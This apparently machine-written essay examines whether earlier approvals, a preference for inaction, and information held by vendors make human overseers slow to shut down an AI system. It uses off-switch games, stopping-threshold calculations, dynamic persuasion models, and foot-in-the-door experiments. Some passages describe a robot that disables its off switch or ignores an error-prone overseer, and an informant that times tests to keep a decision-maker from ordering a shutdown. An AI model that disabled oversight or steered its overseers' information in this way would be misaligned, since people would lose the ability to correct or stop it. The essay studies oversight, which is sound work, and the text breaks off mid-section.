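# How earlier approvals and a preference for inaction affect decisions to shut down an AI system

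## The repeated decision to continue or shut down

Human oversight of an AI system means that specific people watch how the system behaves and step in when it threatens to do harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate activity that must be assigned to someone with the training and authority to do it, which can include the authority to halt the system. The overseers of a system that runs for years decide many times whether to keep it running, and they let it continue every time except the last.

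One worry about this arrangement is that a long run of approvals, even if each is small and reasonable, might make the eventual shutdown psychologically harder than the evidence warrants. Almost none of the relevant experiments involved AI, so how far their findings apply to decisions about shutting down AI systems matters as much as the findings themselves.

### A triage system under monthly review

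Some hospitals use AI for triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how urgently they need care. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes a system that runs in three emergency departments of a single US health system. When a patient arrives, the software uses data that staff routinely collect at triage, such as age, vital signs and main complaint, to estimate the patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission to hospital. It converts those risks into a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which appears on the nurse's screen within seconds with a short explanation. The nurse can follow or ignore the recommendation.

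In the imagined hospital, a manager reviews the system once a month. Her report covers waiting times, how often nurses overruled the software, and patients whom it ranked as low priority but who turned out to be gravely ill. She is the overseer, with the authority at each review to let the system run for another month or shut it down. Stanford Health Care uses a comparable process. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans that specify which metrics staff measure, when they review them, who must act when the numbers change, and what that person should do. The plans are meant to support decisions about which systems to update, modify or decommission.

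Gaube and colleagues would call the manager's work systemic oversight, which means reviewing a system's behaviour over days or weeks. The nurses do real-time oversight, correcting single recommendations as they come in. Findings about one job may not hold for the other, because a nurse who overrules the software about one patient leaves it running, whereas the manager is deciding whether to keep the whole system running.

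The manager's approvals are either renewals or extensions. A renewal lets the system keep running with its existing powers. An extension gives it more scope, access or unsupervised time, for example by letting it send low-priority patients to a fast-track clinic at night without a nurse's confirmation. With monthly renewals, she makes the same decision twelve times a year, whereas with repeated extensions she has to approve something larger each time. Experiments in which people agree to a small request and then face a larger one therefore resemble extensions much more than renewals. A fault can also do more harm after an extension, so the manager should want stronger evidence before granting one, whatever she has approved in the past.

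The outcome if the manager does nothing also matters. In the example, the system keeps running by default, but a hospital could reverse this. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) raises the possibility of "sunset" clauses for health systems that keep changing as they learn and that nobody can monitor properly. The licence would last only a short time, and then the system would have to go through validation again. Under such a clause, a manager who skips the meeting has in effect shut the system down. A general reluctance to act would therefore favour continuing in the original example and stopping under a sunset clause.

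A decision to renew or shut down a system is history-dependent, the central term here, if the manager's own past approvals affect it even when her information and prospects are held fixed. Suppose two hospitals run identical systems with identical records. One manager has approved her system eleven times. The other took over last week and has read all eleven monthly reports. Both know the same things and face the same prospects if the system stays or goes. If the first renews and the second shuts down, the first manager's past approvals may explain the difference, but one of the two may also just be more cautious. Telling these explanations apart would take many pairs of managers, ideally with the roles assigned at random.

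Learning from experience is different from being swayed by one's earlier approvals. Eleven months without incident are evidence that the system works, and a newcomer who has read the reports has the same evidence.

### What models of the off switch leave out

In *The Off-Switch Game*, the best-known formal work on shutdown, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have reason to let a human switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act without asking, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the human. She knows whether the action would do so, but the robot is unsure.

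An example with invented numbers shows the benefit of waiting for the human to decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average (6 minus 4), and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

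Waiting for the human helps only if she decides fairly well. If she chose wrongly 40% of the time, both when the robot should continue and when it should stop, waiting would be worth 2, the same as going ahead. With any more errors, the robot would serve her better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

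Suppose the overseer in the game is too lenient, so that she lets through all of the good actions but also half of the bad ones. With the same numbers, waiting is worth 4 to the robot. If she lets all the bad ones through, waiting is worth 2, the same as going ahead. The robot never gains by disabling the switch in this example. But making a machine entirely willing to accept shutdown doesn't correct the overseer's leniency, and the human could still get nothing from having the switch because she never presses it.

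In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows, and let the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. They show that the best joint plan can then have the machine act without asking, even when the human is perfectly rational, and that giving the human more information can make the machine ask less often.

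Both games last a single round, so the human has no earlier approvals that could bias her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work, and some of that work now exists, but it doesn't address the effect of earlier approvals. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, sets up a game with many rounds in which the human's choice may depend on everything that came before. But the guarantee that the human comes out ahead requires vigilance, which in the one-round version means that she switches the machine off whenever she expects stopping to be better. An overseer whose past approvals make her reluctant to stop the machine would violate this condition. Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control, using a meter that rises as the machine takes risky or irreversible actions, but the equations don't include the human's growing reluctance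 to stop it.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, also studies repeated rounds. In this model, past rounds affect the human only as evidence, which she uses to revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule. In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way. The floor operator can't see this. She puts the chance of a hidden hazard at 30%, values a safe retrieval at 430 and a hazardous one at minus 840, and so expects an average gain of 49. She would let the robot proceed if it asked, so it doesn't ask, and the dangerous grasp goes ahead. This happens because she lacks information, not because of earlier approvals or any bias. When a hospital keeps a faulty triage system running, its manager may also lack information, so the bad outcome alone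 isn't evidence that her earlier approvals influenced the decision.

### The claim in four premises

The idea that a series of approvals makes shutdown too hard combines four premises, which call for different kinds of evidence.

1. Past approvals change the next decision. This is a claim about cause and effect, so the best evidence comes from experiments in which chance determines who has made an earlier approval and who has not. Records of real managers are much weaker evidence. Systems that have collected many approvals were probably better systems to begin with, and managers would be right to go on approving them.

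2. The change favours continuing. The same experiments can show this if they report the direction of the effect. The direction isn't obvious in advance. A manager who has said yes eleven times might feel that the twelfth review calls for a harder look, or might have come to regret one of the eleven.

3. The change grows with the number of approvals. An experiment with a single earlier approval cannot show this, however large its effect. It takes series of different lengths. Perhaps the first approval does all the work, and the twelfth review is no harder than the second.

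4. The change exceeds what past experience with the system justifies. This needs a yardstick, meaning an account of what an unbiased overseer would decide on the same record. Decision theory can supply one. So can an experiment in which the earlier approval carries no information about the system, since any influence it then has is excess.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, because the other three could all be true of a perfectly rational manager. Each approval keeps the system running for another month, which adds to its record. If the record is clean, each month should make her harder to persuade that the system is faulty. Waiting can also be useful because it keeps the choice open while more data arrive. An observer who saw only that she had grown slower to consider shutdown could not tell whether she was biased or responding rationally.

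The third premise also affects how much replacing the manager would help. If reluctance to shut the system down builds up with every approval, replacing the manager once a year would keep it low. If one approval is enough to produce it, a replacement would help at the new manager's first review but hardly at all after that.

Psychologists have described several effects that could underlie parts of the claim. Two involve a sequence of decisions. In the foot-in-the-door effect, agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. A series of small steps can also draw people along when each step is close to the one before. Escalation of commitment is persistence after bad news beyond what the prospects justify, so it requires an earlier decision and a disappointment. Two other effects require no earlier approvals. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from inaction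 less severely than equal harm from action, and status quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state. A manager with a strong form of either bias could find it hard to shut a system down at her first review. That would be a problem for oversight, but it would not be history dependence and would need a different remedy.

### Difficulties that are not psychological

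A manager may also fail to shut a system down because doing so is difficult. Gaube and colleagues separate two preconditions for a successful intervention. The first is the overseer's capability, which includes her authority, skills and willingness to act. The second is feasibility, which covers whether the intervention is available, how much effort and money it takes, what harm it might do, including to reputations, and what the organisation's policies allow. The psychological question is about willingness, but people, especially those outside the hospital, can easily mistake a practical obstacle for unwillingness.

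Some obstacles are technical. The hospital may have no working switch, or the triage software may share so much with the patient record system that nobody can turn off one without disturbing the other. Others are contractual, such as a licence that commits the hospital to pay until the end of the year. (The fee is a cost of stopping only if stopping would save the money. If the hospital owes it either way, it is no reason to continue.)

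Practical dependence is probably the most important of these for the triage example, and Levin and colleagues give some idea of its size. They compared the 180 days before and after the software arrived in each department. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the three departments handled 9.6% more visits without additional staff or space. This was a before-and-after comparison, and some of the researchers have ties to the vendor, so the software may account for less of the improvement than these figures suggest. But if the software does account for most of the improvement, a department that switched it off would face the larger number of patients at close to its old speed. Patients would wait longer and some might come to harm, which is a legitimate reason for a manager to hesitate.

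Staff can also lose skills. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a hypothetical hospital that adopts an AI planning tool and sees early efficiency gains, but six months later has concerns about a quiet drift in routine planning. One safeguard in the scenario is a monthly drill in which staff plan without the tool to maintain their skills. The scenario is only an illustration, but triage nurses could plausibly lose skills in the same way. The 2021 framework that suggested sunset clauses also recommends a plan for safely removing a system that starts to fail or consistently underperforms. Such a plan makes stopping easier in practice, whether or not the hospital's manager becomes more willing to stop.

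This kind of dependence complicates studies of real overseers because it tends to grow as approvals accumulate. After two years, the manager has approved the software twenty-four times, and the department has rearranged its work around it. If she now finds shutdown harder than she did at the start, either fact could explain it. Comparing her with a new manager helps separate the two explanations, because missing staff, lost skills and a tangled record system would make shutdown just as hard for the newcomer, while her past approvals could affect only her.

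## When continuing is the reasonable choice

Comparing an experienced manager with a newcomer could show that past approvals affect the decision, but not which of the two decides better. Judging that requires knowing what an unbiased overseer would do with the same information. The answer from a small model with invented numbers is more favourable to continuing than one might expect.

### One month, then two

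Suppose a month of operation is worth +10 to the hospital if the triage system is sound and −40 if it is faulty, and shutting it down is worth 0. The manager thinks the system is faulty with probability p. If only one month is at stake, continuing is worth 10(1 − p) − 40p on average, or 10 − 50p. This is positive when p is below 20%, which is therefore her stopping threshold, the probability of a fault above which she should shut the system down.

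In a two-month version of this example, an incident report appears during the first month with probability 0.8 if the system is faulty and 0.1 if it is sound. The manager sees whether there was a report before she decides about the second month, an opportunity the human in the single-round off-switch game doesn't have.

Say she starts at 22%, slightly above the one-month threshold. The first month alone then loses 1 on average (10 minus 11). If no report appears, Bayes' rule lowers her probability of a fault to about 6%, and she should renew. If a report does appear, the probability jumps to 69%, and she should shut the system down. There are four possible outcomes:

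| State of the system | Incident report | Probability | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No | 0.702 | +10 | +10 |
| Sound | Yes | 0.078 | +10 | 0 (shut down) |
| Faulty | No | 0.044 | −40 | −40 |
| Faulty | Yes | 0.176 | −40 | 0 (shut down) |

The expected value of these outcomes is about +4.3, so she should continue, even though she expects a loss in the first month.

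The threshold comes from the same calculation with p as a variable. She runs the system for a second month only if no report has appeared, so that month adds 10 × 0.9(1 − p) − 40 × 0.2p, or 9 − 17p. The two months together are worth 19 − 67p, which reaches zero when p is about 28%. The threshold was previously 20%, and it has risen even though a faulty month does as much harm as before.

The reason is the option value of waiting, which is the gain from keeping a choice open while more information arrives. If the manager had to commit to both months at the outset, continuing at 22% would be worth −2. If she can stop after a report, it is worth +4.3, because she would usually stop a faulty system before its second month. The gain disappears if she would renew regardless of what the report contained.

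The case for continuing also depends on the information being available only from live use. Suppose the hospital could learn just as much by running the software in the background for a month, with its recommendations hidden from the nurses. At 22%, this would be worth about 5.3, which is better than continuing, because the hospital would avoid the expected loss in the first month and keep the choice open. The threshold for live use would return to 20%. But if switching the system back on caused a loss of more than about 1.3, through retraining or disruption, continuing would again be the better choice at 22%. The option value of waiting is always a reason to avoid irreversible steps, but it favours continued operation only when a pause would cause large losses or provide little information.

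Adding a third month, with another chance of a report before it, raises the threshold to about 35%. Months raise the threshold only if they are still ahead, and the number of past approvals is not part of the calculation. If the licence expires on a fixed date, the threshold therefore falls as that date approaches, from 35% with three months left to 28% with two and 20% with one. A manager with eleven renewals behind her and one month left should be less willing to continue at a given probability of a fault than she was at the start.

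### Legitimate reasons for history to matter

History can still affect a rational overseer's decision by changing her evidence or her prospects. The clearest case is a good record. If the probability of a fault starts at 22%, two months without a report lower it to 1.4%. A report in the third month then raises it only to 10%, and the manager should renew. If the same report had come in the first month, it would have raised the probability from 22% to 69%, and she should have stopped.

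This calculation assumes that a system is either faulty from the start or sound for good. Real systems change when a vendor updates them or when the patients change, and an extension may put a system in a setting where it has no record. Suppose a sound system has a 5% chance of developing a fault each month. Then the probability of a fault never falls below about 6%, however long the clean record, and a single report raises it to about 39% for the following month. That is enough to justify shutdown with one, two or three months left. A manager who gave an old record full weight would renew when she should stop. She would be misjudging the evidence, and a newcomer reading the same file could make the same mistake.

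Shutting a system down can also cause disruption. If that disruption counts as a loss of 5, and continuing would avoid it, the one-month threshold rises from 20% to 30%. If the hospital has to remove the software next month anyway and would suffer the same disruption then, continuing only delays the disruption, and the threshold stays at 20%.

Users' reliance on the software can similarly be a reason to continue, although it tends to grow with the approvals. The manager should count in full what the department would lose from a shutdown, even if she now thinks the hospital should never have become so dependent. The money the hospital spent on installation, however, is a sunk cost and gives her no reason to continue.

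In each of these cases the evidence or the prospects have changed, so none of them is history dependence. Because such cases occur, a long run of approvals is poor evidence of bias. Suppose 100 hospitals each have a perfectly rational manager and a system with a 22% chance of being faulty. In the first month, reports appear at about 25 of them, and the managers there shut their systems down. Of the 75 or so systems left, only four or five are faulty. Their managers will mostly go on approving them, and a researcher who surveyed only the systems still in use would find many unbroken runs of approvals.

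A manager who continues when the benchmark favours stopping would be better evidence of bias. At a fault probability of 40% with two months left, for example, continuing loses 7.8 on average. But to establish bias, a researcher has to know both the manager's probability and what is at stake. Someone who put the harm of a faulty month at 90 rather than 40 would set the one-month threshold at 10%, and might call a manager who renewed at 15% biased when the two only disagreed about the harm. Real hospitals rarely have precise figures for these, so the benchmark is much more useful in experiments, where the experimenter sets the probabilities and payoffs.

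### When someone else controls the information

The example so far has assumed that nobody controls when the incident report arrives. If the vendor instead runs the tests, and earns money for as long as the hospital uses the system, it can lead even a perfectly rational overseer to delay a shutdown by choosing what to reveal and when. Economists study this kind of influence as dynamic persuasion. Their results are theorems about idealised firms, regulators and investors, not findings about AI systems.

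*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) applies its model to a regulator deciding when to recall a drug and a manufacturer that wants the recall to happen later than the regulator does. Both see public news about the drug's risks, which changes unpredictably over time, but neither knows at first whether the drug is harmful. The manufacturer can find out by running tests, and it chooses when to run them and how conclusive they are. It can't hide the results or pay the regulator to wait, and in the basic model it can't commit to future tests. The regulator takes the manufacturer's motives into account.

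Even without the manufacturer, she would have a reason to wait, because a recall is irreversible and public news keeps arriving. In the standard formula that Orlov and colleagues use, a decision-maker acts only when the expected benefit of acting is at least β/(β − 1) times the cost. The value of β depends on how volatile the news is, whether it has a trend, and how heavily she discounts the future. With a discount rate of 5% a year, volatility of 30% a year and no trend, β is about 1.67, so she would wait until the expected benefit was 2.5 times the cost.

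In a version of the triage example without the incident reports, one month remains and the manager puts the probability of a fault at 30%. Without more information, she would shut the system down. The vendor is a heavily biased informant because it wants the system to run whether or not it is faulty. It offers a test that never flags a sound system and catches a faulty one about 42% of the time. The test has a 12.5% chance of finding a fault. If it finds none, the manager's probability of a fault falls to exactly 20%, where she is indifferent between shutting the system down and letting it run. The model assumes that she then lets it run.

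The vendor has raised the chance that the system runs for another month from 0 to 87.5%. The manager has gained nothing on average, because continuing at her threshold is worth 0 to her. A conclusive test would have been worth 7 to her, since she would have run the system only if it was sound.

Orlov and colleagues call this pipetting, after the laboratory tool for releasing liquid in drops. The manufacturer stays quiet while the regulator is willing to wait. When public news brings her to the point of ordering a recall, the manufacturer tests just enough to have a good chance of keeping her at that point without a recall. To an outsider, this could look like a series of inconclusive tests, each followed by a decision to continue. Orlov and colleagues suggest that such a series could be a warning sign of problems with the product.

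The manufacturer would often do better by promising to reveal information later. In the earlier example, with two months and a 30% probability of a fault, the vendor could promise a conclusive test at the end of the first month. The first month loses 5 on average, but the second is now worth 7, because the manager will run it only if the system is sound. Continuing is worth +2 overall, so she accepts a month she would otherwise have refused. In the full model, Orlov and colleagues prove that the best way to make the regulator wait is to commit to revealing everything at a later date.

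Whether the manager believes the vendor's promise depends on how much their interests differ. After the first month, a vendor that wants the system to run regardless would rather offer another weak test than the conclusive one. The manager can foresee this, so she doesn't believe the promise, and the vendor has to fall back on pipetting.

If the informant's bias is small, the promise is credible because the informant will want to keep it. Once the risk is high enough that a manufacturer would itself lose money on a harmful drug, it has its own reason to run a conclusive test. Knowing this, the regulator waits longer than she would have on her own. If the test reveals harm, the manufacturer recalls the drug voluntarily. The recall comes later than she would have ordered it had she known about the harm all along, but on average she is better off than without the manufacturer's tests.

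The same two parties can move from one pattern to the other. A manufacturer may begin by pipetting, and the regulator becomes a little less suspicious each time a test reveals no harm, until she is willing to wait for the conclusive test. Orlov and colleagues also show that the same outcomes can arise if the manufacturer knows from the beginning whether the drug is harmful.

If the informant instead wants the decision-maker to act early, the decision-maker can hold out for the next piece of information, because she knows the informant will be tempted to supply it. In equilibrium, the informant reveals everything at once, and it can even end up worse off than if it had been unable to provide any information. In this model, control over the evidence is a more reliable advantage for a party that wants to delay a shutdown than for one that wants to hasten it.

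These results concern hard evidence, meaning tests whose results the regulator can trust. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2015) studied a company whose headquarters must rely on the word of an informed but biased manager, for example about when to close a plant. If the manager prefers to act late, headquarters often learns everything he knows, but later than is efficient. According to Orlov and colleagues, when the bias is large, verifiable tests can still persuade the decision-maker to wait, but advice alone cannot.

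Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, analyse a much wider range of preferences, in a setting where the informant controls all the information the decision-maker receives. They find that if the informant always gains from delay, its best policy leaves the decision-maker no better off than if she had chosen at the start with no further information. She waits because the promised information is just valuable enough to make up for the delay.

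Koh and colleagues also find that the informant may not need a binding promise. Without one, it would have an incentive to delay the promised information whenever the decision-maker was more than willing to keep waiting. It can remove this incentive by releasing partial information along the way, so that she is always only just willing to continue. A bare recommendation to continue would not be enough in such cases. *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2026) reaches a related result for a platform that tries to hold a user's attention. The platform's best strategy is to send rare but decisive signals, leaving the user as uncertain as at the start until one arrives. This strategy also works without long-term commitment.

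A vendor might not want its system to run for as long as possible, though, since a prolonged failure could damage the vendor's reputation. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Accelerator and Brake*, consider an informant with a preferred stopping date, such as a board member who knows more than the chief executive about the value of a research project. If the informant can bind itself to a disclosure policy, the best policy has at most two disclosures. Before the preferred date, the informant reveals a poor project with some probability, so that hearing nothing encourages the decision-maker to continue. After that date, the informant confirms a good project with some probability, so that hearing nothing persuades the decision-maker to stop.

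In this model, commitment is necessary if the decision-maker starts out too pessimistic to continue until the informant's preferred date. Chen and Liu explain that the substitute for commitment found by Koh and colleagues doesn't work here because it requires a decision-maker who continues only to wait for information, whereas Chen and Liu's decision-maker would also continue because a good project is beneficial. The triage manager is like Chen and Liu's decision-maker, since a sound system is worth running for its own sake. A vendor facing a sceptical manager might therefore have to make its promise binding, perhaps by handing the tests to an independent laboratory. Orlov and colleagues suggest that drug companies can gain from outsourcing trials for this reason, and their model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative on average but come later.

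All these decision-makers know what the informant wants and draw the correct conclusion from a weak test or from silence, but a real manager may not. If she mistook the vendor's 42% test for a conclusive one, she would treat a clean result as proof that the system was sound, when the chance of a fault was still 20%. Both this mistake and rational waiting can occur without any earlier approvals. A newcomer with the same reports and the same beliefs about the vendor would wait just as long as a manager who had renewed the system eleven times.

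## The foot-in-the-door effect

In the foot-in-the-door effect, agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly by asking members of the public for favours. If it applies to renewing an AI system, a manager would be more likely to renew if she had signed the earlier approvals herself. Who signed them would make no difference to a manager who renews because of the system's record or because more information is on the way.

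The foot-in-the-door effect is easy to confuse with the low-ball procedure, in which someone accepts a proposal and the terms then get worse. Suppose the manager agrees to let the triage software send patients to the fast-track clinic at night, on the understanding that a nurse will check a sample of cases. Before the change takes effect, the vendor tells her that no nurse will be available, and she goes ahead anyway. She received only one request and stuck to her answer after the terms got worse. In the foot-in-the-door procedure, she would have granted one request and later received a second, bigger one. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, treats the two as separate techniques. Low-balling can happen at an overseer's first review, so it isn't evidence that a series of approvals makes stopping harder.

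### The original experiments

Freedman and Fraser (1966), in *Compliance without Pressure*, ran two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller who said he represented a consumer group telephoned women at home and asked if they would answer some questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called again and asked if they would let five or six men into the house for two hours to go through the cupboards and classify the household products. Of the women who had received the soap survey call, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of a control group that received only the larger request.

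The women might have agreed because they now knew the caller, so Freedman and Fraser added two more groups. In one, the caller described his organisation and the survey but asked for nothing, and 28% later agreed to the visit. In the other, he asked whether the women would answer questions, and told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents for now. Of that group, 33% later agreed to the visit. According to Dolinski, neither figure was significantly higher than the control group's. Neither familiarity with the caller nor agreeing to answer questions therefore seems to explain much of the effect, since the clear increase came only when the women went on to answer them.

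This complicates the comparison with an overseer, who may have nothing more to do after giving her approval. A manager who only ticks a box is more like the women who agreed to a survey that never took place, while one who spends two days on the monthly report and then defends the renewal before a committee is more like the women who answered the questions.

In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser's team went door to door, making one of four small requests at each house. Two weeks later, different people, who didn't know which request each household had received, asked residents to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving billboard in the front garden for a week or more.

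| First request | Agreed to the billboard | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| Display a three-inch safe-driving sign | 76% | 25 |
| Sign a petition for safe driving | 48% | 23 |
| Display a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 48% | 21 |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 47% | 19 |
| None | 17% | 24 |

The effect was largest when the two requests concerned the same cause and the same kind of action. But it was substantial even when they had neither in common and came from different people, so it can't depend on a relationship with the person who asks. If it carries over to hospitals, a new sales representative at the vendor would benefit from approvals the manager gave the previous one.

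The beauty petition is also the best evidence here for the fourth premise, that past approvals have more influence than they should. Signing it gave residents no evidence about whether a billboard in the garden was a good idea, so it shouldn't have affected a rational resident's decision. However, each group had only about twenty people, and Freedman and Fraser assigned whole street blocks to the same request, so neighbours' answers may not have been independent. Because nobody received more than one earlier request, the experiment also can't show whether the effect grows with the number of approvals.

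Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the 1966 paper, notes that Freedman and Fraser counted everyone they had first approached, including people who refused the small request, a detail many textbooks miss. In the soap experiment, about a third of the women refused the small request, and none of them later accepted the visit. Leaving them out would have raised the acceptance rate from 53% to nearly 80% and made the comparison unfair, because the control group still included the sort of people who refuse everything. A study of overseers could easily be biased in the same way, since managers who have approved a system eleven times may have been more willing than others to approve things from the start.

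### Why a first yes might matter

Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed three decades of research and concluded that several psychological processes operate at once. Some raise compliance and some lower it, which would explain why the technique works in some experiments, fails in others and occasionally backfires. Different processes lead to different predictions about someone whose job is to conduct reviews.

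Freedman and Fraser favoured an explanation that the psychologist Daryl Bem later developed into self-perception theory. Bem proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, as an outsider would. A woman who wonders whether she likes soap operas may notice that she watches them every day and conclude that she does, unless something external explains her behaviour, such as a research company paying her to watch. Similarly, someone who freely signs a petition may come to see herself as a person who supports good causes, and a later request appeals to that self-image.

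If this is right, refusing a request should have the opposite effect. Snyder and Cunningham (1975), in *To comply or not comply*, tested this by telephone. They asked some people to answer 8 questions, a request nearly everyone would accept, and others to answer 50, a request nearly everyone would refuse. A different organisation then asked both groups, and a control group that had received no earlier request, to answer 30 questions. In the control group 33% agreed, compared with 52% after the small request and 22% after the large one. With only about thirty people in each group, neither difference from the control group is very reliable, but the gap between 52% and 22% is hard to attribute to chance. A manager who had turned down one extension might therefore find it easier to turn down the next, and this history dependence would favour caution.

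An overseer's salary weakens the self-perception explanation, but may not rule it out. Her job explains why she held the review, but not why she approved the system, unless her superiors made clear that they expected her to. If they did, she has an external reason for approving it and no need to infer that she believes in the software. If she was free to decide, she might draw that inference. She might also conclude that she is someone who approves systems after checking them carefully, and that self-image would make her no more lenient towards a faulty one.

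Researchers still disagree about how much self-perception contributes to the effect. In *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, Gamian-Wilk argues that carrying out the first request can change people's self-image and so make them more likely to comply with the next. But she also presents evidence for two separate foot-in-the-door strategies that work through different mechanisms.

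Whether or not they are paid, people like to act consistently with what they have said and done, and to have others see them doing so. The effect should therefore be stronger for a manager who signs her approvals and presents them to colleagues than for one who votes anonymously on a committee. But whether consistency favors keeping the software depends on what she committed to. If she wrote in January that she would renew it only while serious errors stayed below a certain rate, shutting it down in June after the rate rose above that limit would be consistent with her commitment.

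Commitment, in Burger's list, is a separate process. Someone who has taken on a project may feel bound to see it through, particularly if the new request continues the old one. Being paid might even strengthen this feeling, since overseeing the software may have become part of the manager's job. (Defending a decision after it has gone badly is a different matter, which belongs to escalation of commitment.)

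Burger also includes conformity, or going along with what others seem to be doing. If most nearby hospitals have renewed the software, the manager may feel pressure to do the same. But a newcomer who had never approved the software would feel the same pressure, so it wouldn't explain any effect of the manager's own earlier approvals.

Reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to be restricting their freedom to choose, works against the effect. A second request straight after the first can provoke it. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, varied both the delay between the requests and the person making the second one. Compliance rose in every combination except when the same person made the larger request immediately. In that case, people were less likely to agree than a control group that received only the larger request. A vendor who asked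 for more access in the same meeting as a renewal might therefore do worse than one who asked only for the access. Monthly reviews leave plenty of time for the irritation to fade, so reactance is unlikely to protect the overseer there.

### How large the effect is

Later researchers have mostly found a much smaller effect than Freedman and Fraser did. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have repeatedly found the foot-in-the-door effect since Beaman and colleagues published one in 1983. But *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* (Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski, 2020) notes that the pooled effects tend to be small, and that nobody has since obtained one as large as the original.

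*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) combined 217 results, from more than 31,000 participants, on how a good deed affects what people do next. Among foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help, donations or similar favours, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59).

If a third of people would agree to the larger request when asked directly, a standard conversion shows that an effect of 0.44 raises the proportion to about 53%, and the ends of the interval correspond to about 46% and 59%. The 53% figure is very close to what Snyder and Cunningham found. On the same scale, the effect in Freedman and Fraser's soap experiment is about 0.75, and their largest billboard effect is about 1.5, more than three times the average.

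An increase from 33% to 53% would still matter a great deal among hospital managers, but it may not apply to them. Ferguson and colleagues left out studies of requests with no moral content, such as taking part in market research, so their average comes from appeals to people's generosity. A vendor asking for a wider licence is making a commercial proposal. The manager may see it as a way to help patients, but a decision about software may involve very little generosity.

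Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski also repeated the original procedure directly in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Overall compliance fell over the same period. This is a failure to replicate, but it may have as much to do with the request as with the theory. As Macmillan Learning points out, few women today would probably let a group of strange men search their homes because of a phone call. If nearly everyone refuses, whatever the caller asked before, the experiment has little chance of detecting an effect. Still, the size of the effect in California in 1966 is a poor guide to its size elsewhere, especially in a setting as different as a hospital committee.

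Asking managers whether their earlier approvals sway them would not be enough to find out, because people can be wrong about what influences them. When Dolinski asked his students about another technique, a stranger's light touch on the arm, they were convinced that it would make them refuse to sign a petition. In experiments, it makes people more likely to sign.

### When past behaviour pushes the other way

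In moral licensing, someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do a bad one afterwards. In the best-known demonstration (Monin and Miller, 2001), participants who first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely than others to express discriminatory attitudes in an imagined hiring decision. A joint replication by many laboratories found an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original.

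Ferguson and colleagues found licensing reliably only when the second behaviour was bad, such as cheating, with an average effect of 0.25. They found no reliable reduction in later good deeds. The 0.25 estimate calls for some caution because other researchers have failed to replicate several prominent licensing results. A reanalysis of two earlier meta-analyses, using better methods for detecting unpublished null results, also suggested that the average effect in those studies might be close to zero.

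Licensing could push an overseer towards either approval or refusal. A manager who refused an extension in March might feel she had proved her vigilance, and so let a doubtful renewal through in April. A manager who saw her past approvals as favours to the vendor might feel she had done enough for it and could now refuse without guilt. Both stories fit the theory, and the experiments don't show which is more likely, because none of them involved anything like a review.

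The results on bad deeds are somewhat more useful. In a second meta-analysis, of 132 results, Ferguson and colleagues found that people who had done, recalled or imagined something wrong tended to do more good afterwards, with an average effect of 0.27. They found no reliable tendency to continue behaving badly. So a manager who regretted one of her eleven approvals might be stricter at the twelfth review. But she would first have to admit to herself that the approval was a mistake, which is easier in an experiment on recycling or charity than in a job where the mistake may have harmed patients.

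### When a machine makes the request

In the triage example, the vendor or a head of department would normally ask for an extension. Software can also make the request itself, for instance by displaying a message on the manager's screen that asks for access to more of the patient record. The billboard experiment suggests that who makes the second request is not essential, and two experiments have tested whether the requester needs to be human.

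*Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) recruited 1,008 people from email lists to visit a humanitarian organisation's website. Some visitors were asked to sign a petition and then to donate, while others were asked to donate straight away. Asking for a signature first increased compliance with the donation request. The web pages weren't designed to resemble a person, so the effect doesn't seem to require a conversation.

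Adam, Wessel and Benlian (2020), in *AI-based chatbots in customer service and their effects on user compliance*, used a banking chatbot that answered a question about using a debit card abroad. The chatbot then asked half the participants for a rating from one to five stars, before asking everyone to fill in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes. Separately, Adam and colleagues gave half the chatbots a more human manner, with a name (Alex), small talk and sympathetic replies.

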